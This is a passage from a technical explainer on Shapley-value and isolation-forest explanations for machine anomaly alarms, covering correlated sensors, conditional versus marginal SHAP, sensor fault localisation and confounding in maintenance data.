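Local-DIFFI can't distinguish between two sensors on the same path, so its ranking comes entirely from differences between trees. The depth-weighted vote ranks torque first only because the algorithm happened to pick it first.

### How well these scores do in tests

Kartha and colleagues took normal records from six public datasets, raised some of the inputs to three times their maximum, and checked whether the explanation changed for those inputs and no others. Their method's error was similar to SHAP's and equal to or lower than Local-DIFFI's on every dataset. The method was also five to ten times as fast as SHAP, taking about 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per record. However, the artificial anomalies were very crude, because readings triple in few failing machines.

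A further test with two inputs used points that were anomalous almost entirely because of the first. Their method gave that input nearly all the credit, while Local-DIFFI gave it about 60%. But the credit moved back towards an even split when the point hadn't been in the forest's training data. New alarms normally come from such points, so the cleaner results may overstate how well the method works in practice.

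Frizzo and colleagues compared ExIFFI with three other methods by removing inputs in order of importance and measuring how well the detector still found anomalies. If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked inputs first should lower precision quickly, while removing the bottom-ranked ones first should have little effect. On the simulated chemical plant, with 52 inputs, ExIFFI and a general-purpose method called AcME-AD did best. On data from coffee machines, with 15 successive water-flow readings as inputs, ExIFFI did best, while DIFFI and AcME-AD ranked useless inputs near the top.

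SHAP did badly on the chemical plant data, but the test used KernelSHAP, a slow general-purpose approximation, with only 2% of the data as background. KernelSHAP took 112 seconds to explain one record, compared with 0.016 seconds for ExIFFI. The result has little bearing on Tree SHAP, which is much faster and is exact for the value function it uses. The comparison with DIFFI is also uneven, because DIFFI explained an ordinary isolation forest, while the other methods explained an extended one that detected anomalies better.

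*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) reports by far the worst result for a score of this kind. The paper introduces a different detector and tests the depth-weighted vote as a baseline. Diop generated correlated data with 50, 100 or 200 inputs and shifted three or six of them in each anomaly, so it was known which inputs were responsible. Each method was measured by the chance that it ranks a shifted input above an unshifted one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The depth-weighted vote got 0.498 when the inputs shifted independently and 0.499 when the shift broke the correlation between them. On 33 real datasets, it got 0.031 on a test of whether the top-ranked inputs drive the anomaly score, measured from −1 to 1. A random ranking got −0.004.

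The near-chance figures probably arise because the algorithm picks the sensor for each cut at random, so a sensor's position near the root is not evidence that it helped isolate the anomaly. With 100 inputs and perhaps ten cuts on a path, most of the votes go to inputs unrelated to the anomaly. Diop cautions that this is the simplest way to read an isolation forest and that the tests did not include DIFFI. The tests did include SHAP, with much better results, but applied it to Diop's own detector. The figures are therefore evidence against one simple score, and do not show how well DIFFI, ExIFFI or Tree SHAP would do on the same data.

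### One odd reading or an odd combination

Visser and colleagues tested whether explanations can distinguish a record with two odd readings from one whose readings are odd only in combination. They made two datasets, each with two relevant inputs and two that were noise. In the first, normal records cluster around (1, 0) and outliers around (0, 1), so either input alone is enough to identify an outlier. The second adds normal records around (0, 0) and (1, 1), so an outlier's individual values are common and only their combination, (0, 1), is rare.

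The forest found the outliers perfectly in both datasets. SHAP and DIFFI gave the two relevant inputs similar importance in both, so neither method showed how the datasets differed. Shapley interaction values did show the difference. On a scale where higher means more anomalous, the interaction was negative in the first dataset, where the inputs are redundant, and positive in the second. (These signs also flip in raw path length.) ExIFFI's overall rankings have the same limitation as SHAP and DIFFI. Frizzo and colleagues got similar rankings for anomalies with two separate causes and for anomalies that needed both inputs, and had to plot the scores of individual records to tell them apart.

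This matters for the heat-dissipation alarm, where neither temperature is odd by itself. If air and process temperature topped the list, a mechanic could end up checking two sensors that are both reading correctly. A strong positive interaction between the two temperatures would point to the gap between them.

Visser and colleagues also used a dataset of glass samples, in which one class of outliers supposedly stands out for its barium and aluminium. Interaction values scored 0.96 out of 1 for identifying those two elements, against 0.84 for SHAP and 0.81 for DIFFI. But they also found magnesium highly important for this class. If it is, the methods were scored against an incomplete list of elements, and the three scores are hard to interpret.

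### Diagnosing rotating machinery without fault labels

Brito and colleagues went further and used the rankings to identify the fault. Their method relies on vibration measures that engineers already associate with particular defects. For example, damage to a bearing's outer ring produces vibration at a frequency that engineers can calculate from the bearing's geometry. An anomaly detector flags a record, SHAP ranks the inputs, and the method discards general measures such as overall vibration strength. It then diagnoses the defect associated with the highest-ranked input that remains.

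They tried this with eleven detectors on three datasets. With the isolation forest, the results were:

| Dataset | Fault | Expected top input | How often it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bearing run to failure, 984 records | Outer ring | Outer-ring frequency | 99.57% |
| Gearbox, 936 records | Eight kinds of damage, all in the first stage | Any of four first-stage inputs | 86.12% |
| Test rig, 1,418 records | Unbalance (557 of the records) | Vibration at the rotation speed | 55.83% |

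The near-perfect bearing result comes from one bearing with one fault, so a method that always answered "outer ring" would have scored 100%. The test is also partly circular. Brito and colleagues marked the fault as starting at record 531 because the outer-ring frequency became visible there, then counted the method as correct when it ranked that frequency first.

In the gearbox, four of the six specific inputs belong to the first stage, so picking one at random would be right 67% of the time, and the 86% is only somewhat better. For unbalance, a random choice among four inputs would be right 25% of the time, so 56% is a real but modest success. Brito and colleagues accept almost any ranking for mechanical looseness and combined faults because they consider all four inputs relevant, so those cases don't test whether the rankings are correct.

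The explanations depended heavily on the choice of detector. On the bearing, SHAP pointed to the outer ring for 99% of the anomalies from one detector and to the rolling elements for most of those from another. On the test rig, a histogram-based detector was the best of the eleven at finding faults, yet for unbalance its most frequent top input was vibration at three times the rotation speed. The expected input was the most frequent top input for only three of the eleven detectors. A detector can therefore separate faulty records from healthy ones very well using measures that an engineer wouldn't associate with the fault.

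Local-DIFFI was 6.5 to 8 times as fast as SHAP on these data but made more mistakes on the bearing and the gearbox. Brito and colleagues report "distances" of 0.348, 0.127 and 0.455 between the two methods' rankings and conclude that the methods behave similarly. But they describe the gearbox as the case with the least agreement, even though it has the smallest distance. The figures make more sense as correlations, which would mean that agreement was weak in all three cases.

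### Training a classifier to imitate the detector

Tree SHAP cannot directly explain detectors that have no trees. One workaround is to label the data with the detector, train a tree classifier on those labels, and explain the classifier. Kuk, Bobek and colleagues (2023), in *Feature importances as a tool for root cause analysis in time-series events*, did this for a hot-rolling mill in Kraków, where rollers squeeze heated steel slabs into strip. They trained a neural network to reproduce 14,443 records with 35 inputs each and labelled the 1% with the largest reconstruction errors as anomalies. They then trained an XGBoost classifier on the labels and computed its SHAP values.

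The classifier is a copy, and it can differ from the detector in three ways.

The copy can disagree with the detector about which records are anomalous. In the steel mill, the copy's F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was 1.0 for normal records and 0.72 for anomalies. If the two shares were equal, the copy missed 28% of the detector's anomalies. The score for normal records is weak evidence of agreement because 99% of the records are normal.

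A copy can also match the detector's labels by relying on a proxy for the input the detector used. If a detector flags milling records because their speed is extremely low, a copy could reproduce nearly all the labels from torque alone. Its SHAP values would then be largest for torque, which the detector hardly used.

The labels also discard how anomalous each record is. A record just over the 1% threshold and one far beyond it are both labeled 1, so the copy isn't trained to identify what made the second so much more anomalous.

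Kuk and colleagues checked the explanations with an expert from the steel company. Across the four anomalies they charted, temperature inputs gained importance in three, stress in two and torque in one. The expert agreed that temperature should show up, because it matters most in hot rolling generally. This is weak support for the explanations, since he could have said the same before seeing any of the anomalies, and nobody established what had gone wrong in each case.

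A team with an isolation forest can avoid all three problems by applying Tree SHAP to the forest itself. A team that needs a copy should at least leave out the alarms on which the copy and the detector disagree, because the SHAP values for those alarms explain a decision the detector never made.

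## What correlated sensors do to SHAP values

A copy of a detector can rely on torque in place of speed because each reading can largely be predicted from the other. Most sensors on a machine are linked in a similar way. A heavier cut raises torque, motor current and vibration together. A hot bearing raises the readings of all nearby thermometers, and a hot workshop raises the readings of every thermometer on the machine. Engineers add more links when they compute several columns from one signal, such as the strength and spikiness of a vibration, or when they add a power column to a table that already has torque and speed.

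Correlations between sensors matter because every SHAP calculation has to fill in readings for the sensors it treats as missing. Marginal SHAP fills them in as if the sensors were independent, so the model can end up scoring combinations of readings that no real machine could produce. Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlations, but it can assign importance to a sensor that the model never uses.

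### Credit for a sensor the model ignores

The value function of conditional SHAP is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

which is the average score among records that share the alarm's readings in $S$. Unlike marginal SHAP, it never overwrites a reading. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP proposed the conditional version and used the marginal one only as an approximation.

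Take two sensors with a correlation of 0.9, both standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's score is simply the reading of sensor 1. In this alarm both sensors read 3. Marginal SHAP gives sensor 1 a value of 3 and sensor 2 a value of 0. For conditional SHAP, a reading of 3 on sensor 2 suggests a reading of about 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on sensor 1, if the link between them is linear:

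| Order of revealing | Step for sensor 1 | Step for sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Average (conditional SHAP) | 1.65 | 1.35 |

Sensor 2 gets 45% of the credit, although disconnecting it would not change the score. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and correlation $\rho$:

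$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_1 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 x_1$$

The first term is the marginal SHAP value. The other two move credit between the sensors and vanish when they are uncorrelated.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but when they added it to the features to be explained, conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero value and the values of the actual inputs shrank.

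The heat-dissipation rule also changes. With the earlier rates for correlated conditions, a small temperature difference (A) holds in 20% of the records, low speed (B) in 10%, and both in 8%. Knowing A raises the average score from 0.08 to 0.4, because B holds in 40% of the records where A does. Knowing B raises it to 0.8. Conditional SHAP therefore gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(0.4-0.08)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.26, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12(0.8-0.08)+\tfrac12(1-0.4)=0.66$$

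The marginal values were 0.41 and 0.51. Low speed gets more credit under the conditional values because it is the better clue to the other condition. A slow machine usually has a small temperature difference too, but a machine with a small temperature difference usually isn't slow. Unlike the path-dependent values, the conditional values don't depend on which condition the tree tests first. Neither tree's path-dependent values matched the conditional values of 0.26 and 0.66.

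### Scores for machines that cannot exist

Marginal SHAP never credits a sensor the model doesn't use, but it mixes readings from different machines. In the milling data, the process is on average 10 K warmer than the air, with a standard deviation of 1 K. The alarm's air temperature is 302.5 K. To calculate the value of knowing only this temperature, marginal SHAP puts 302.5 K into every background record and keeps each record's own process temperature, including those from cold days. If the temperatures follow normal distributions with the spreads given for the dataset, the temperature difference is below 7 K in about 41% of these hybrid records, compared with about one in 740 real records.

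A tree's prediction for such a hybrid record depends on where the tree's splits happen to lie. The training data had almost no records in that region, so the leaf that the hybrid reaches got its value from other kinds of records. Two models can therefore agree on every real record and still have different marginal SHAP values, because they disagree on the hybrids.

Computed columns make this worse. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a model whose third input is the product of the first two. If an analyst fixes the first two and takes the third from another record, the product is almost certain to be wrong. Adding a power column to the milling data would cause the same problem, because a hybrid could combine a torque and a speed that make 7 kW with a power value of 5 kW.

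The two versions can give quite different values even for a model that makes no mistakes on the hybrids. For example, a model might use only the temperature half of the heat-dissipation rule and score 1 when the difference between process and air temperature is below 8.6 K. Under the same assumptions, about 8% of real records score 1 (the 20% used above was for illustration). With the air fixed at 302.5 K, 69% of the marginal hybrids score 1, but only 8% of real records with air at that temperature do, because the process is also warmer on warm days. For the alarm, whose process temperature is 310.8 K, marginal SHAP gives 0.74 to the air and 0.18 to the process, while conditional SHAP gives 0.48 and 0.44. The nearly even split seems to reflect the fault better, because the fault depends on the gap between the two temperatures.

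Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this kind of fault on a larger scale, using 10,000 generated records with 20 inputs each. In a normal record, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of a hidden switch set to 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five inputs read the opposite value. An isolation forest found every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if those five inputs had the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases when there was very little noise and in two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

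The hybrids caused the errors. Half the background records came from the other position of the switch, so combining them with the alarm's healthy readings produced records that looked like outliers. Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their data, which gave the conditional calculation an advantage that no plant has. The test is also strict, since the whole explanation counts as wrong if one input out of 20 is misplaced.

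A plant could avoid much of the problem without conditional SHAP by limiting the background to records with the switch in the same position as in the alarm. Within one position, the readings in a normal record are independent, so this background would produce far fewer false outliers. On a machine, the switch might be the kind of job or whether a pump is running. Avoiding false outliers is a second reason to match the background data to the job, besides making the comparison more useful.

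### When two sensors carry the same signal

Correlation also affects which sensors the model itself uses. Suppose a gearbox has two thermometers a few centimetres apart. They separate failure records from healthy ones almost equally well, so a few noisy readings can determine which one the training algorithm picks for a split. If the model is retrained on next month's data, the algorithm may pick the other.

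A boosted model that considers every input at every split may keep choosing the same thermometer. A random forest tends to use both, because each split considers only a random subset of the inputs. If each split draws three of six inputs, exactly one of the two thermometers is available 60% of the time.

The standardised sensors show what this does to the explanations. Three models could be almost equally accurate, and all of them give this alarm a score of 3:

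| Score | Marginal SHAP (sensor 1, sensor 2) | Conditional SHAP (sensor 1, sensor 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 3, 0 | 1.65, 1.35 |
| Sensor 2 | 0, 3 | 1.35, 1.65 |
| Average of the two | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The marginal values correctly describe three different models. They show that the first model relies entirely on sensor 1, and so would lose its only source of information if that sensor's cable broke. The conditional values show this less clearly. But the change between the first row and the second doesn't help a crew find which part of the gearbox is hot. When the leading sensor changes after retraining, the crew should check whether the old and new leading sensors are correlated before looking for a change in the machine.

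Frye and colleagues produced a similar case deliberately. They trained a neural network on census data to predict high incomes, then adjusted it to stop using the column for sex. The original and adjusted networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, but the conditional values stayed much the same because other columns still carried information about sex.

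Some training methods choose less arbitrarily among near-duplicate inputs. Chen and colleagues (2020) compared two kinds of linear model. The lasso tends to pick a few inputs from each correlated group and ignore the others, while the elastic net spreads its coefficients across the group. With the elastic net, even marginal SHAP values share credit among correlated inputs, because the model uses them all. Considering fewer inputs at each split should likewise help a tree model spread its reliance across correlated inputs.

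Sharing credit among correlated inputs creates its own problem, which Kumar and colleagues demonstrate for conditional SHAP. Adding an exact duplicate of an existing input changes the values of all the inputs, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the milling table gains a second speed column, identical to the first. In the two-condition alarm, the temperature difference drops from 0.26 to 0.24, and each speed column gets 0.34, down from 0.66 for the single column. With four identical speed columns, each gets 0.17 and the temperature difference gets 0.22, so it moves to the top of the list even though the machine and the alarm are unchanged. Duplicates that the model ignores don't affect marginal SHAP, but if a forest splits its tests among four copies, each copy's marginal value will shrink in much the same way.

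### Marginal or conditional

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version because they think SHAP should explain a program. They distinguish a machine's real temperature from the number fed into the model. Air and process temperatures in the machine affect each other or share causes, but an analyst can change one of the model's inputs and leave the others as they are. If the goal is to measure each input's effect on the output, the missing inputs should keep their usual distribution, whatever the known values are. They therefore warn against attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

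Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional version fundamentally flawed. Each of the two orders in the table for the standardised sensors matches a different causal story. The first row gives sensor 1 all the credit, which makes sense if the quantity it measures drives the one sensor 2 measures. The second row makes sense if the influence runs the other way. Conditional SHAP averages the two rows, even when neither story is true and both sensors merely respond to the same load. This is a good objection to interpreting conditional values as effects, but a weaker one to interpreting them as information, because sensor 2 does help to predict the score.

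On the other side, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that marginal values can be very wrong when inputs are correlated, even for a linear model. In simulations with three and ten inputs, they measured how far each method's values were from the "true" Shapley values, which they defined as the conditional ones. With a linear model and normally distributed inputs, the marginal method did well when the inputs were independent but did worse than all the conditional methods at higher correlations. Because of how the true values were defined, these experiments show how well each method estimates conditional SHAP values but can't show that those are the right values to estimate.

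Frye and colleagues give a better reason for wanting conditional SHAP values. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the conditional value function is the probability of failure given the known readings, so the SHAP values show how much each reading reveals about failure. They checked this on drug-use survey data with ten yes-or-no inputs, training a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible groups of inputs and measuring how much accuracy each input added. The results agreed with the conditional SHAP values of a single forest trained on all ten inputs. Path-dependent Tree SHAP roughly followed the marginal values instead, although Kumar and colleagues classify it as a conditional method.

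Chen and colleagues (2020) think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and give an example favouring each. In the first, they ranked the inputs that made a model rate loan applicants as risky, then set the top-ranked inputs to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. With their linear model, it had to, because an input's marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting it to its average. In the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a lasso model, the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The lasso had left out some of them in favour of correlated genes, and conditional SHAP gave the omitted genes some credit.

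An engineer who wants to know why the model raised an alarm, or whether it would still do so with a different reading, needs marginal SHAP, like the loan applicant. An engineer who wants a list of sensors that may be worth checking is more like the geneticist, and conditional SHAP may be more useful. But conditional SHAP will list sensors that merely accompany the cause as well as the cause itself, so it can't replace a diagnosis.

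Kumar and colleagues accept neither solution and call the choice a catch-22, because the marginal version depends on how a model behaves in regions with no training data, and the conditional version depends on which columns the analyst includes and requires a great deal of extra modelling.

The extra modelling is the bigger obstacle in practice. Conditional SHAP requires a model of how the missing readings depend on the known ones for every possible group of sensors. For the six milling inputs that means 62 groups, excluding the empty and full ones. Looking up matching records fails with as few as two known readings, because few if any records will have a torque of exactly 50 Nm and a speed of exactly 1,350 rpm. Aas and colleagues instead give more weight to similar records, but found that this works well only when a few readings are known (they used it for up to three). For larger groups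 they assume a normal distribution or a related one, which would fit poorly if a machine alternates between two very different jobs. Frye and colleagues train a separate neural network to predict the model's score from partial records. In their 2022 review, Chen and colleagues consider this one of the more promising approaches, but note that the accuracy of any such estimate is hard to check because the true values are unknown for real data.

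Marginal SHAP with a matched background therefore seems the better default for explaining individual alarms from a tree model. It is exact for the chosen background, and its main fault shrinks as the background records become more similar to the alarm.

A team that does compute conditional values can at least separate credit for the model's use of an input from credit for what that input reveals about other inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) splits each value into these two parts, direct and indirect. For the two standardised sensors, all of sensor 1's 1.65 is direct and all of sensor 2's 1.35 is indirect, so the unused sensor is easy to spot. But the direct part isn't the same as the marginal value, which was 3 for sensor 1.

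### Adding knowledge of cause and effect

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object to both versions because neither accounts for why the inputs are correlated. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature. Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both at 13 °C, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Similarly, a gearbox at 70 °C might be normal under a heavy load and alarming under a light one.

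Their value function is the average score if someone physically set the quantities in $S$ to the alarm's readings and let everything else respond. Raising the load would warm the gearbox, but heating the gearbox would not raise the load. Asymmetric Shapley values, an alternative proposal, keep the conditional value function but average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. For the two standardised sensors, where the model uses only sensor 1, the results are:

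| Link between the sensors | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drives 2 | 3, 0 | 1.65, 1.35 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 2 drives 1 | 3, 0 | 1.65, 1.35 | 1.65, 1.35 | 0.3, 2.7 |
| Something else drives both | 3, 0 | 1.65, 1.35 | 3, 0 | 1.65, 1.35 |

In the last row, the causal and marginal values are the same because changing what one sensor measures does not affect what the other measures. Machine sensors are commonly correlated because they respond to the same load, so marginal SHAP values often match causal ones without requiring any causal knowledge. If the load is itself an input, it affects the other inputs, and the marginal and causal values differ.

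Heskes and colleagues prefer their own version partly because the asymmetric one is fragile. In one of their examples, the output is 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, even though neither input affects the other. Likewise, for the "and" rule with independent conditions, putting the temperature difference first would give it 0.08 and low speed 0.90.

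Both methods require someone to know which inputs affect which others. Chen and colleagues, in 2022, considered this impractical because the causal links are unknown in the vast majority of applications. It may be more practical in maintenance, since engineers know that load produces heat and seldom the reverse, and the method of Heskes and colleagues requires only a partial causal ordering of the inputs. However, a controller complicates this. If it slows the spindle when the temperature rises, and the speed also affects the temperature, the influence runs in both directions.

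*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes ManifoldShap, a compromise that needs less knowledge. The method builds the same hybrid records as marginal SHAP but discards the unrealistic ones before averaging. This requires a second model to classify records as realistic or unrealistic, and the SHAP values depend on the cutoff it uses.

We can compare all of these methods on the temperature condition of the heat-dissipation alarm, because AI4I's rules generate the process temperature from the air temperature. For ManifoldShap, the calculation below accepts any record in which the two temperatures differ by 7 to 13 K.

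| Method | Air, 302.5 K | Process, 310.8 K | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.74 | 0.18 | Background records |
| ManifoldShap | 0.63 | 0.29 | A test for realistic records |
| Conditional | 0.48 | 0.44 | The link between every group of readings and the rest |
| Causal | 0.43 | 0.49 | Which quantities drive which |
| Asymmetric, air first | 0 | 0.92 | An order of causes and effects, and the same links as conditional |

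The top row attributes the prediction to warm air and the bottom row to a cool process, and both are reasonable descriptions of the same temperature gap. The air is 2.5 K warmer than average. The process is only 0.8 K warmer than its own average, which is about 1.7 K cooler than it would normally be on such a warm day. The asymmetric values take the air temperature as given, so they match the earlier comparison with a healthy record in equally warm air, where the whole attribution went to the process temperature. An engineer can therefore get much the same answer from marginal SHAP by choosing background records with the same air temperature, which is simpler than switching methods.

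### Grouping the sensors

In every row of that table, the SHAP values for the two temperatures add up to 0.92. If the explanation showed only that total, labelled "temperatures", the methods would agree and the mechanic would know to look at the gap between the two temperatures. Aas and colleagues similarly suggest calculating Shapley values as usual, then combining those of dependent inputs into one figure for each group.

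An analyst can also treat a whole group as a single player from the start, so that all its readings become known together. This can give slightly different results from adding up the individual values afterward. With the duplicated speed column, adding up the conditional values gives 0.24 for the temperature difference and 0.68 for speed. Treating the two speed columns as one player gives 0.26 and 0.66, the same as without the duplicate. This approach also produces fewer impossible hybrids, because readings in the same group always come from the same record.

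The Owen value, another rule from game theory, gives a value to each sensor as well as to each group. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group appear consecutively. The members' values add up to the value that the group would get as a single player. In the duplicated table, each speed column gets 0.33. The temperature difference stays at 0.26, however many copies of the speed column there are. The Owen value prevents duplicates from changing the balance between groups, but it doesn't determine which of two near-identical sensors should get the credit.

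All these methods require someone to choose the groups, and the results depend on the choice. Correlation alone is a poor guide. In the milling data, speed and torque have a correlation of −0.88, about as strong as that between the two temperatures. But the heat-dissipation rule uses speed and not torque, so grouping them would hide which one the crew could change to prevent the failure. The two temperatures make a better group because the rule uses only their difference. Sensors that measure the same thing, or columns computed from one signal, are also safe to combine.

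Grouping does not remove the effects of correlation between groups. If the temperatures form one group and speed is the other input, the earlier rates still give 0.41 and 0.51 with marginal SHAP, and 0.26 and 0.66 with conditional SHAP.

### When a healthy sensor gets the blame

Some researchers have proposed using Shapley values to identify which sensor is faulty or under attack. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) examines how correlation affects this idea. Its scorer uses the known probability distribution of healthy readings instead of a tree model. The score is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability density, so rare readings score high. For a group of sensors, the scorer uses the distribution of that group alone, so no missing readings need filling in. The test declares a sensor faulty if its Shapley value exceeds a fixed threshold.

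When the sensors are independent, Blum and colleagues prove that this test makes exactly the same decisions as a much simpler one that scores each sensor by itself. With correlation, the tests differ. They simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added an error of between 1 and 20 units to sensor 2 in half of the 20 million runs. Sensor 1 was always healthy. As the error grew, the probability that the Shapley test blamed sensor 1 approached one. The simpler test of sensor 1 was unaffected, because it never looks at sensor 2. (The text gives a standard deviation of 2 for the readings, while the caption of the graph gives a variance of 2, so the largest error was either 10 or 14 standard deviations.)

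The formula shows why this happens. Let sensor 1 read exactly its average and sensor 2 be $w$ standard deviations from its own. Leaving out constants that don't depend on the fault, the scores are

$$v(\{1\}) = 0, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \frac{w^2}{2}, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = \frac{w^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}$$

The score for both sensors together is higher than for sensor 2 alone, because a high reading on sensor 2 is even stranger when sensor 1 hasn't risen with it. Shapley's rule gives sensor 1 half of this increase:

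$$\phi_1 = \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,v(\{1,2\}), \qquad \phi_2 = \Bigl(1-\frac{\rho^2}{2}\Bigr)\,v(\{1,2\})$$

At a correlation of 0.8, sensor 1 gets 32% of the score and sensor 2 gets 68%. These shares don't depend on the size of the fault or on the standard deviation, so the discrepancy between the text and the caption doesn't affect them. Sensor 2 always ranks first, which is correct. But the score grows with the square of the fault, so a large enough fault pushes sensor 1 above any fixed threshold. A fault of five standard deviations gives sensor 1 a value of 11 and sensor 2 a value of 24, so a crew that replaced every sensor with a value above 10 would replace both.

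The ranking isn't always right, either. With two sensors, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their individual scores, so the one further from its average always ranks first. Suppose a heavy job should push both readings up by three standard deviations, but sensor 2 is stuck at its average. Sensor 1 gets 68% of the attribution, even though it correctly reports the heavy load.

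The result doesn't apply directly to SHAP values for a tree model, which has a different score and has to fill in missing readings. The general warning still applies, because when a mismatch between two sensors causes an alarm, Shapley's rule will usually split the attribution between them. A threshold on individual SHAP values is then a poor way to decide which sensor to replace.

A follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026), uses a scorer designed for a known type of fault. The fault adds a constant to sensor 1, and sensor 2 is always healthy. Fang and Blum conclude that the sign of the correlation between the sensors determines whether the Shapley test is better than testing sensor 1 alone. In their simulations with a fault of 1.5 standard deviations, testing sensor 1 alone had an error rate of 23%. The Shapley test's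 error rate was 3% at a correlation of 0.8 and 31% at −0.8.

That conclusion can't be right. Recording sensor 2 with the opposite sign turns a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8 without adding or removing information. The formula that Fang and Blum derive for the Shapley value gives the same decisions either way, with an error rate of about 12%. The reported 3% is also impossible, since even the best possible test would be wrong 10.6% of the time. Their proof mistakenly assumes that a term with the same sign as the correlation is always positive.

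With that corrected, the Shapley test beats the test of sensor 1 alone at both correlations, by 12% to 23%. Sensor 2 helps because it shows how much of sensor 1's reading is due to the load. This works only because the scorer already has the information that sensor 2 is healthy, which the scorer in the 2025 paper lacked.

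## How a correct account of the model can name the wrong cause

Even when every sensor works and the SHAP values are exact, a crew that relies on them can make the wrong repair. A model learns whatever separates failures from healthy records in its training data, which may be an operator's reaction to a fault or a workshop's replacement schedule. The SHAP values then correctly show that the model used this pattern, but the pattern is not what caused the fault.

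### The weak coolant pump

Suppose a machine tool's coolant pump is wearing out. It carries away less heat, so the temperature rises. The heat damages the machine, and the operator responds to it by reducing the speed. This brings the temperature most of the way back down, but the pump is still weak, and some of these machines fail anyway.

The plant has no sensor for coolant flow. By the time it stores a record, the temperature looks nearly normal again, so the model learns little from temperature and relies on speed. Suppose 1,000 shifts produced these failures (the figures are invented):

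| | Normal speed | Slowed by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy pump | 16 failures in 800 shifts (2%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| Weak pump | 6 in 10 (60%) | 27 in 90 (30%) |
| All shifts | 22 in 810 (2.7%) | 28 in 190 (14.7%) |

Slowing a machine halves its risk of failure whether the pump is healthy or weak. Yet across all shifts, slowed machines fail about five times as often as the others, because nearly half of them have a weak pump. A model that uses only speed gives a slowed machine a risk of 14.7%, compared with an average of 5%, so low speed gets a SHAP value of +9.7 percentage points. This value describes the model correctly, and if an engineer raises the speed in the record and reruns the model, the score drops to 2.7%.

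On the real machines, raising the speed would cause more failures. If the operator had left the 190 slowed machines at normal speed, 54 of the 90 with a weak pump and 2 of the other 100 would have failed, for a total of 56 failures instead of 28.

The milling alarm also has a low speed, but there the right advice is to raise it to 1,400 rpm, which prevents the failure because AI4I's rules make low speed one of the causes. SHAP values can't distinguish the two situations, because they come only from a model's scores, and both models give slow machines a higher score.

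Suppose a coolant-flow sensor gives a new model the condition of the pump as an input, and the model reproduces the four risks in the table. For a slowed machine with a weak pump, marginal SHAP gives the pump +37.7 points and low speed −12.7, so the sign for speed is now right. Conditional SHAP still gives low speed +3.4 points, because a slowed machine is more likely to have a weak pump. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) criticizes conditional SHAP for this backward inference from effect to cause. Causal Shapley values avoid it, but only if someone supplies the causal order.

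### Proxies and operating conditions

The SHAP library's documentation includes a similar example, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained an XGBoost model to predict who would renew a subscription. The SHAP values showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal less likely. But customers who need the product use it more, so they find and report more bugs, and they also renew more often. Need, which the model had no column for, plays the same part as the weak pump.

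Another input, advertising spending, had no effect on renewal. The model used it because it reflected two inputs that did, monthly usage and how recently the product had been upgraded. Torque could be a similar proxy in a heat-dissipation alarm. Acting on such a proxy wastes a crew's effort, which is less serious than the damage done by speeding up the machine with the weak pump.

Dillon and colleagues then tried double machine learning, which removes from both the input and the outcome whatever the other columns can predict, then looks for a link between what remains. It correctly found no evidence that advertising mattered (a p-value of 0.85), but it estimated a large negative effect for discounts when the true effect was slightly positive. The sales force had given the largest discounts to customers with little need for the product, and no column recorded that need. Statistical adjustment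 therefore depends on having a column for the common cause. A plant that records coolant flow could correct for the pump, but one that doesn't would need other evidence, such as a physical test.

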